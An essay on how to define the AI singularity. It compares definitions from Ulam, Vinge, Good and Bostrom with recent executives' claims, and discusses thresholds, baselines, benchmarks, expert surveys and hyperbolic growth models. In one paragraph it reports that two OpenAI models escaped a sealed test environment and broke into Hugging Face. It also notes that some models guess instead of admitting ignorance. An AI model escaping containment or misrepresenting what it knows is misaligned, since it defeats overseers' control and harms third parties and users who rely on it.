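# Defining the AI singularity: capability thresholds, baselines and real-world impact

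## What people mean by the singularity, and what makes an event well posed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, usually brought about by artificial intelligence (AI), after which human life would no longer follow familiar patterns. Some people use the term for the moment when AI becomes more intelligent than any human. Others mean growth that accelerates without limit, AI that improves itself faster and faster, or a future that humans can no longer predict. These events could happen decades apart, and some could happen without the others. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, credits part of the word's popularity to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045. By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies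 were using the word to describe the present.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast of 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on another podcast, on 6 December, he said people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". The first remark puts the event in the present, while the later one puts it in the future. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) quotes a blog post from June 2025 in which Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". These remarks are too imprecise to date the singularity. A charitable reader can take all three as loose talk about a period with blurred edges, and the 2025 post, called "The Gentle Singularity", does describe a gradual change.

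The journalists who reported the remarks had to supply their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. In December, Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, described it as AI that advances beyond human control and comprehension, while Stanciuc described it as change too fast for people to follow. Sanders also noted that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold or set date.

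Other executives have been no more exact. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". Elon Musk said at Davos in January that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). In July he declared that the singularity was under way.

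Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the July remark in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter do not think this amounted to a singularity, which they define precisely as machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's systems do neither. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it, so the models that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack. They concede that models help write code and generate training data, but say this happens only inside a loop that people start.

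A model with fixed weights can still do part of the research that produces its successor, so the argument about fixed weights is weaker than it looks. In 2025, Altman called this kind of help "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research behind more capable AI, which then does the next round. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis spoke of "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive. The two sides disagree about how much of the work people can still do if the label is to apply, and neither gives a figure.

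Riemer and Peter's other argument is more fundamental, but it weakens their own verdict. They argue that human and machine intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If they are right, a definition that says "machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence" cannot be applied, and the proper reply to Altman is that his claim has no settled meaning, not that it is false.

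The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes roughly that complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He writes that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the term, and then he also says that the singularity has not arrived. Hassabis told Axios that he had picked words that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare. That is a reason to use a word, but it doesn't help anyone check the claim.

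### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of the term in this sense is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence does not mention intelligence or machines, and the wording may be Ulam's own, since he was reporting a conversation.

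The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought machines into the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create minds greater than human ones by one or more of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would merely have more technical riches than it could absorb. Later in the essay, though, he described the "essence" as an intellectual runaway, in which greater minds make still greater ones at a quickening pace. He also called the singularity a point where existing models of the world must be discarded. Riemer and Peter's "precise meaning" simplifies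 Vinge's account and omits three of the four routes.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This forecast is unusually frank, but he described no observation that would show whether it had come true. Two careful readers of the essay could look at the same world on the last day of 2030 and disagree about whether the event had happened.

### What the accounts have in common

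*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), one of several attempts to clarify the term, draws on nearly a decade of conferences and essays and concludes that all careful accounts share three components. Acceleration means that some quantity grows at a rising rate. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, whether it takes hours or decades. Superintelligence means minds so far above human ones that measures such as IQ become meaningless.

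The formula is useful mainly because it shows which questions remain open. Authors disagree about which quantity accelerates, and Eden's list includes intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, total output of goods and services, and the rate of energy flow through a gram of matter. These could easily begin to accelerate in different decades. Calling a change a discontinuity is also partly a judgement about its importance. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity on a cosmic scale. If superintelligence begins where the measures stop working, nobody can use those measures to say when it began. Eden notes a further ambiguity, which is that some authors expect superintelligent machines and others expect enhanced humans.

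He also thinks that the word comes from black holes rather than from mathematics. Ulam's sentence suggests otherwise, because "essential singularity" is a standard term in complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. The two mathematicians would have known the term well, though we don't know whether they meant it technically.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field differently, into three schools of thought. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one.

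| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when key technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future after that point is wholly unpredictable |
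| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts two strong claims. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out such forecasts, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim holds that progress would by then have left the old curve far behind. Someone who says only "the singularity" may be relying on the plausibility of all three core claims while asserting a strong claim that two of the schools would reject. According to AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment,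 the problem of making AI do what its makers intend, no longer use the word much.

### Capability, impact, thresholds and baselines

Much of the disagreement over Altman's July remark comes from mixing evidence about capability with evidence about impact. Capability is what an AI system could do if someone asked it and equipped it for the task. Impact is what changes in the world because people use AI or because AI acts. Marcus's reply uses both kinds of evidence. He points out that employers who cut staff in favour of AI are hiring again and that the promised age of abundance has not come, which are facts about impact. He also proposes a test of capability, listing ten things that an AI as good as the best humans ought to be able to do. An AI could pass all ten while employers went on hiring, because firms are slow to reorganise or because the AI costs too much to run. It is also possible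 for an AI with fairly limited capabilities to replace all the workers in some offices.

In medicine, a long time can pass between AI helping to design a drug and the drug helping patients. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to create rentosertib, a drug for a progressive lung disease. Sanders reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed that it had dosed the first patient in a trial that should enrol 320 people over 52 weeks. The AI contributed to the design well before that dose, and any effect on how long patients live will come well after it. A singularity defined by AI designing such drugs would therefore have a different date from one defined by the drugs curing people.

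The other distinction is between a threshold and a baseline. A threshold is the level of some quantity at which the event counts as having happened. A baseline is the human performance, or the state of the world, against which people compare AI. In Musk's phrase "smarter than any human", the baseline is the smartest individual and the threshold is just above that person's level. A definition that requires AI "far smarter than any human" raises the threshold but keeps the same baseline, while one that requires AI smarter than all humans working together changes the baseline.

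Baselines can also move without anyone noticing. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test that then existed. Whether a machine with the same score would have beaten "humans" depends on whether the human may use the workstation. The baseline could also move under Altman's December proposal. He wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, but says the limit need not be permanent because he thinks people will get smarter. Under such a rule, an unchanged AI could be over the limit one year and under it the next.

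### Four conditions

Call an event well posed if evidence could settle whether it happened, and roughly when, whatever the taste of the person judging. A definition of the singularity describes such an event, and one worth the name, if it meets four conditions:

1. It names a quantity that someone could measure or count.
2. It sets a threshold for that quantity against a fixed baseline, one that stays put while people and AI change.
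3. Some obtainable evidence would settle whether the quantity has crossed the threshold, and would date the crossing.
4. Crossing the threshold carries the consequences that make people care about a singularity.

The accounts above imply that a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity before it can claim accelerated growth and a break in history. David Thorstad, building on earlier work by Eden and colleagues, holds the same view in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The choice of quantity can reverse the conclusion. Altman said in December that AI will make society far richer while gross domestic product, the usual measure of economic output, "may go down". If so, measured output would slump while quality of life rose sharply.

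Evidence of the singularity may arrive only after it has begun. At an event hosted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis predicted that people will realise ten years from now that they were standing in the foothills. Such a delay is acceptable, since economists routinely date recessions after they have begun. But Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the change begins while daily life still seems normal, as Altman believes, people could treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. A definition that allows for such a start therefore needs some possible finding that would count as "not yet".

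The fourth condition is needed because the other three are too easy to meet on their own. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The quantity was points, the threshold was more than half of them, the baseline was the reigning champion, and the date is beyond dispute. Few people would call the win the singularity, because so little followed from it. Yudkowsky made a related objection to an old definition from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, who placed the singularity at the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. He asked what makes that moment interesting apart from its definition.

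Choosing a definition still requires some judgement, because people care about different consequences. They can argue about that choice in advance, but once they have made it, nobody's values should affect whether the event has occurred.

### The clarity test and Hadamard's condition

These conditions draw on two older ideas. One is the clarity test, which forecasters use to check the wording of a question. It comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard of Stanford University described it using an imaginary clairvoyant. She knows every fact about the future but has no opinions and will not guess what the questioner meant. A question passes if she can answer it without first asking for clarification.

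"Will humanity have entered the singularity by 2030?" is ambiguous because "the singularity" has more than one meaning. "Will AI be smarter than any human by the end of 2027?" is better, but it still leaves open which tasks count, whether the human may use a computer, and whether one success in a hundred attempts is enough. "Will a computer win a match against the reigning world chess champion before 2000?" needs only a note on the rules of the match.

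The third condition requires obtainable evidence because the test relies on a clairvoyant who knows things ordinary judges do not, such as what a company keeps on its private servers. Capability is difficult even for her to judge, because it concerns what a system would do if someone equipped it properly, which may never happen. A definition based on capability therefore has to specify which trials count.

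The other idea comes from the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in the early twentieth century asked which problems in physics make sense as mathematics. In the modern textbook definition, a problem is well posed if it has a solution, has only one, and the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Hadamard gave an example in which the last requirement fails. Take Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures in a flat plate, and suppose that along the edge y = 0 both the temperature and its slope into the plate are zero. The temperature is then zero everywhere. Now let the slope along the edge ripple slightly, as sin(nx)/n. The solution becomes sin(nx)·sinh(ny)/n². With n = 50, the ripple in the data is never larger than 0.02, yet the temperature one unit in from the edge reaches about 10¹⁸, so no thermometer is accurate enough to make the calculation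 useful.

In a definition of the singularity, the wording corresponds to the data of a problem and the date to its solution. A change of wording that most readers would barely notice should not move the date by decades.

How far a change in the threshold moves the date depends on how fast the quantity grows. If it grows by a fraction g each year, multiplying the threshold by k delays the crossing by ln k / ln(1 + g) years. Doubling the threshold therefore delays the crossing by about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but by less than three years at 30%. Careful wording alone cannot guarantee a stable date, because the same definition is more sensitive to its threshold when growth is slow.

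Definitions based on a share of human tasks are especially sensitive to the exact threshold. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across "most or all" cognitive tasks, but "most" and "all" can be reached at very different times. If AI can already do 90% of the tasks on some list and the remainder halves every five years, it has already reached "most", but it takes about 17 years to reach 99% and about 33 to reach 99.9%, and it never reaches "all".

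## AI that is more intelligent than any human

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, treats this as a more specific prediction than the remark Ulam attributed to von Neumann. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His definition covers every intellectual activity, but he cared most about machine design, because a machine that excelled at it could design even better machines.

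Good's "all" and "any" together set a baseline that no living person meets, because the machine has to beat the best chess player at chess, the best topologist at topology and the best poet at poetry. Musk's phrase "smarter than any human" can mean something much weaker, that the machine beats each person overall. Suppose three people each score 100 in their own speciality and 20 in the other two, while an AI scores 80 in all three. The AI is smarter overall than any of them, with a total of 240 against 140, but each of them beats it in their own speciality.

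Vinge set a lower threshold than Good did. His "superhumanity" requires only greater-than-human intelligence, and he divided it into weak and strong forms. Weak superhumanity is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so completes a year of thought in about half a minute of their time. Strong superhumanity would be something more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Walsh uses the same example to argue that faster hardware does not by itself make anything more intelligent.

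Speed is easy to measure, but a fast mind of human quality would outperform the best human only on a timed test, since the human would match its results given a few centuries. A strongly superhuman mind would do better even with no time limit, but Vinge described no observation that would identify one.

The definition most people now use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom specifies that he means the best human minds and concedes that the wording is vague. "Virtually all" is an improvement on Good's "all" because one odd failure no longer disqualifies the machine. But to say when AI had met this definition, we would need numbers for "greatly" and "virtually" and a list of the domains.

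In *My Answers to the Big Questions* (2021), a list of beliefs with a probability for each, the social scientist Jacy Reese Anthis defines superintelligence as AGI that is "at least 10 times smarter" than the average human. AGI here means a single AI at least as smart as the average human on every measure, from common sense and memory to physical movement. Anthis concedes in a footnote that "times" is "quite vague", since an IQ score above 1,000 is practically meaningless, and leaves the matter to "future evaluators".

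The footnote is right because an IQ score measures how rare a performance is among people, not how much intelligence produced it. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if scores followed the bell curve all the way up, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score somewhere near 195. A score of 1,000 would mark a performance rarer than one in 10⁷⁸⁰, but we could not infer from that rarity what the performer could do. "Ten times" makes sense for mass or money because those quantities have a true zero and a unit, which IQ lacks.

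Nobody has found either for intelligence, and researchers disagree about what they would be measuring. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) cites a list of 71 definitions and concludes that they do not all concern the same thing. It distinguishes between acting rationally in the moment, learning over a lifetime, and having the full range of human abilities, including language and collaboration. An AI with fixed weights could choose better actions in the moment than any human and still learn nothing from one year to the next.

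### Which human?

Walsh objects that accounts of this kind do not make clear which human a machine must surpass. Human intelligence varies, and he asks whether the machine must exceed the average or "the smartest human ever". He was responding to a 2002 article in which Bostrom predicted that human-level AI would quickly lead to something greater. The objection does not apply to Good, whose standard was the cleverest human there is, but it is a strong objection to the term "human-level" and to most claims executives make about AI on podcasts.

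One reply is that choosing between the average person and the smartest as the baseline is unimportant if the bar is high enough, because a machine far above the smartest person who ever lived is also far above the average person. The choice still affects when the event is said to have happened, because the machine passed the average human earlier, and possibly much earlier. In 1967, Mac Hack became the first program to beat a human in a chess tournament, but its opponent was an amateur, and it took another thirty years for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov. Walsh's question matters much less where AI improves from poor to superb in a year or two.

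Comparing AI with a group raises the same difficulty. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave about 40 strong mathematicians and students, in eight teams, four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the eight teams together solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

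Walsh also doubts that surpassing humans would have the expected consequences. He sees no reason why the human range should be a tipping point, and he lists several ways in which self-improvement could stall. In 2016, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but thought a singularity improbable. If he is right, an AI victory over the best humans could be as easy to date as Deep Blue's and also have too little effect.

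### "All", "most" and the average

Suppose, for illustration, that AI overtakes the best human in mathematics in 2026, in programming in 2028, in medical diagnosis in 2030, in running a company in 2037 and in stand-up comedy in 2059. The year when AI becomes more intelligent than any human then depends on how a definition combines these fields.

| Rule | Date | Date if comedy takes until 2159 | Date if AI never masters comedy |
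|---|---|---|---|
| Last domain ("all") | 2059 | 2159 | Never |
| Median domain ("most") | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Mean of the five years | 2036 | 2056 | None |

If AI must lead in all domains, it cannot meet the threshold until it leads in comedy. A government that wants to know when AI will transform medicine should not have to wait for that. The median date is 2030 however long comedy takes, but AI still cannot run a company as well as the best executive that year. The mean date is 2036, when AI leads in exactly the same domains as it has since 2030.

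Averaging scores instead of years can hide even more. If the best human in each domain scores 100, an AI that scores 300 in mathematics, 150 in programming, 100 in diagnosis, 40 in management and 10 in comedy has a mean of 120. It is therefore "better than the best humans" on average, even though it has a tenth of the best comedian's ability.

The date also depends on the list of domains. If someone splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, all of which AI masters in 2026, the median falls from 2030 to 2028 even though AI's abilities haven't changed. This split doesn't affect the date under the last-domain rule, but anyone can postpone that date by adding a harder domain. Until someone finalizes the list, no number of successes can prove that "AI surpasses humans at everything", although one failure refutes it.

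### Attempts to keep score

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate grade for breadth distinguished narrow systems from general ones, which had to reach a given level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT as "emerging" general AI, roughly comparable to an unskilled person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow.

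Morris and colleagues' answer to Walsh was to compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the reference group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. However, percentiles cannot distinguish a machine slightly better than the best human from one a thousand times better, because both outperform 100% of people. The scale therefore cannot express Good's "far" or Bostrom's "greatly". Morris and colleagues also left the choice of tests to later work.

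*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) specifies tests for AGI, with a well-educated adult as the baseline. The tests cover ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each contributes up to 10 points. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

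The cap of 10 points prevents a very high mathematics score from making up for weakness elsewhere, as it did in the invented scores above. But the total still doesn't show gaps between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90 points and still have a kind of amnesia. If systems were scored by their weakest ability, GPT-5 would get zero, the same as GPT-4, and the score wouldn't reflect two years of obvious progress. Even a score of 100 would show only that an AI matched an educated adult, which is well short of surpassing the best human at anything.

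### Dates decades apart

Surveys show how much these choices matter to experts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, a response rate of about 15% according to the project's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports their forecasts for two events that sound almost identical. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when machines could do the same for every occupation.

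Both definitions concern capability, since the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both also exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, so a machine can satisfy "every" without outperforming humans at such work. "More cheaply" adds a condition missing from Good's and Bostrom's definitions, so a machine that outperforms every surgeon but costs more than one would not count.

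Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years by which the averages gave each event a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the survey's results "full of contradictions" in *AI Impacts Survey*. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several others on particular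 jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That order may have mattered a good deal, because people who have just pictured the hardest case will take "all" more literally.

The form of the question also changed the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The problem is ill-posed by Hadamard's standard, although the cause may be how people handle probabilities as much as the definition.

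*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a newer survey round that AI Impacts published in 2024, gave a median year of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. Grace said in September 2026 that expected dates had moved much earlier again since then. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task have moved about two decades earlier since 2016, while the wording has stayed much the same.

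*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and found a similar split between doing one thing brilliantly and doing most things adequately. Of the US adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and over half. A Nobel-level discovery requires AI to match the best humans only once, in one field, whereas doing 80% of an ordinary job requires it to be competent at most of what the job involves.

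The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, avoids setting an exact threshold by asking about future opinion. In a question discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as an ordinary probability, then reworded after a reader objected. The question will have an answer in 2030, but that answer will depend on the panelists' subjective judgment, which a well-posed event is supposed to exclude.

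### Late 2026

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest part. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The problems come from so many branches of mathematics that probably no single mathematician could match the result. AI has since settled famous open problems too. The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues could not reflect this progress, because GPT-5 had already earned full marks for mathematics in 2025.

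ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

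If capability means what a system could do when properly equipped, the 100% score is the relevant one. The 70.3% score is better for comparing the system with other entrants under the same conditions. Even a perfect score only matches people who can solve every game, so the test cannot show that a machine "far surpasses" humans.

The clearest weakness was that some models guess when they do not know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, instead of admitting ignorance. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A careful specialist would presumably guess less often than Astra did, but these figures only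 compare models with one another, and the definition needs a figure for the best humans.

AI almost certainly did not meet Good's definition in late 2026, because it would have to outperform every person at every intellectual activity. It had met the weaker standard of outperforming the best human in at least one important domain, in mathematics if not in an earlier one. Bostrom's definition cannot be applied until someone lists the domains and specifies how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

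Even if people agreed on a list of domains, they would still have to decide whether one system must cover them all. Astra was excellent at mathematics but guessed freely, while Argon rarely guessed. If a judge may pick the best model for each domain, AI as a whole will surpass the best humans sooner than any single model does. Anthis excludes this approach by requiring "a single" AI, and Good wrote of "a machine". Musk's "AI" could mean either one system or AI as a whole.

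## Growth that accelerates without limit

Some definitions of the singularity are based on the growth of a quantity such as population, economic output or computing power, rather than on a comparison between AI and people. They place the singularity at the point where this growth accelerates without limit. This is close to the mathematical sense of the word, in which a function has a singularity where it stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity.

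Exponential growth has no such point. One equation covers both exponential growth and the kind that does reach infinity:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a)

Here x is the growing quantity, t is time in years, k is a positive constant, and a measures how strongly the growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = k·x^a. If a = 0, the growth rate is always k and the solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The quantity then doubles at regular intervals and remains finite at all times.

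If a is greater than 0, the growth rate rises as x rises. Moving the x terms to one side and integrating from the start to time t gives:

x₀^(−a) − x^(−a) = a·k·t

As x grows, x^(−a) shrinks towards zero, and it gets there when t = x₀^(−a)/(a·k). At that moment x is infinite. Because the starting growth rate g₀ equals k·x₀^a, the date simplifies to:

t* = 1/(a·g₀)

Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic and the date when x reaches infinity a finite-time singularity. If growth starts at 3% a year, that date is about 33 years away when a = 1 and about 67 years away when a = 0.5. With a = 1, the first doubling takes nearly 17 years, the second about eight and the third about four. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years.

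A growth rate can also rise forever without a finite-time singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives the example of a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its own logarithm. The solution is a double exponential, e^(e^(c+kt)), where c and k are constants. Its growth rate eventually exceeds any given value, but the quantity itself is finite at every date. "Growth that accelerates without limit" could describe either this curve or a hyperbolic one, but only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a specific date.

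### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit put the population at 179 billion divided by roughly the number of years left before it became infinite, and differed from the historical estimates by about 7% on average. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

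Von Foerster's group meant the exact day as a joke, but they had an argument for the curve. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, so their growth slows. People communicate, and the group supposed that a larger population could work together as one player against nature. Technology had kept up with the need for food for a hundred generations, so they expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They also calculated that Napoleon, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted the date to within 30 years.

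The first three rows below compare the start of each year with the growth that followed. The last row is one year before the predicted date.

| Date | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
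| November 2025 | 179 billion | 8.3 billion | 99% | Under 1% |

Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since, but the total stayed above the forecast curve for decades. In 1987 *Science* published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was still above the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web article about the model, dates the departure from the curve to around 2000. Anyone who checked only the total would have found the forecast on target more than 20 years after growth had stopped accelerating. About 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted day.

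Birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful, so the model's lack of any resource limit, which the web article gives as the cause of the failure, can't be the main reason. The curve relied on the assumption that people would have more surviving children whenever they could. That stopped being true in Europe and North America in the late nineteenth century, when families grew richer and had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did.

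The curve would eventually have failed no matter how many children people wanted. In its last year, the population would have had to double in six months and then again in three, and both periods are shorter than a pregnancy.

### Why growth sped up in the first place

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains why a hyperbola fits so much of history. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves its technology faster. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population p. He also assumes that before modern times, better technology increased population rather than income per person. If output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is a number below 1, income per person stays constant only if population grows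 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with a = 1.

Kremer's figures run from one million BC, when the population grew by about 0.0003% a year, to 1990. They broadly fit the model until the recent slowdown, and he showed that a more general version, in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough, fits the slowdown too. But the value of *a* depends on details that are hard to determine from ancient data. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, *a* falls from 1 to about two-thirds. Starting from 2% growth, the model then reaches infinity in 75 years instead of 50.

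Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read the same history as a series of steps. In a 2000 paper, he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate was steady within each mode and roughly a hundred times higher than in the one before. If another mode followed the pattern, the world economy would double in a matter of days. In this account, a singularity is the switch from one mode to the next, and growth never becomes infinite.

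Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, weighed the smooth account against the stepped one. He cites Kremer's comparison of five regions that had no contact with one another as evidence for the smooth account. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. Five regions is a small sample, though, and Davidson concedes that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The evidence for steps is that growth around the industrial revolution was faster than a smooth model by his colleague David Roodman predicts. Davidson thinks both mechanisms played a part. I put little weight on Hanson's figure for the next growth mode, since it extrapolates from only two earlier switches.

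### A finite stand-in for infinity

No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity. Even exponential growth in energy use has to stop, because after about 300 years of growth at 3% a year, humanity would be using more energy than the Earth receives in sunlight. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that economic output can outgrow its physical inputs. The energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. This is a good reason to doubt that physical limits will constrain growth soon, but it doesn't make infinite output possible, because measured output is the sum of a finite number of sales at finite prices.

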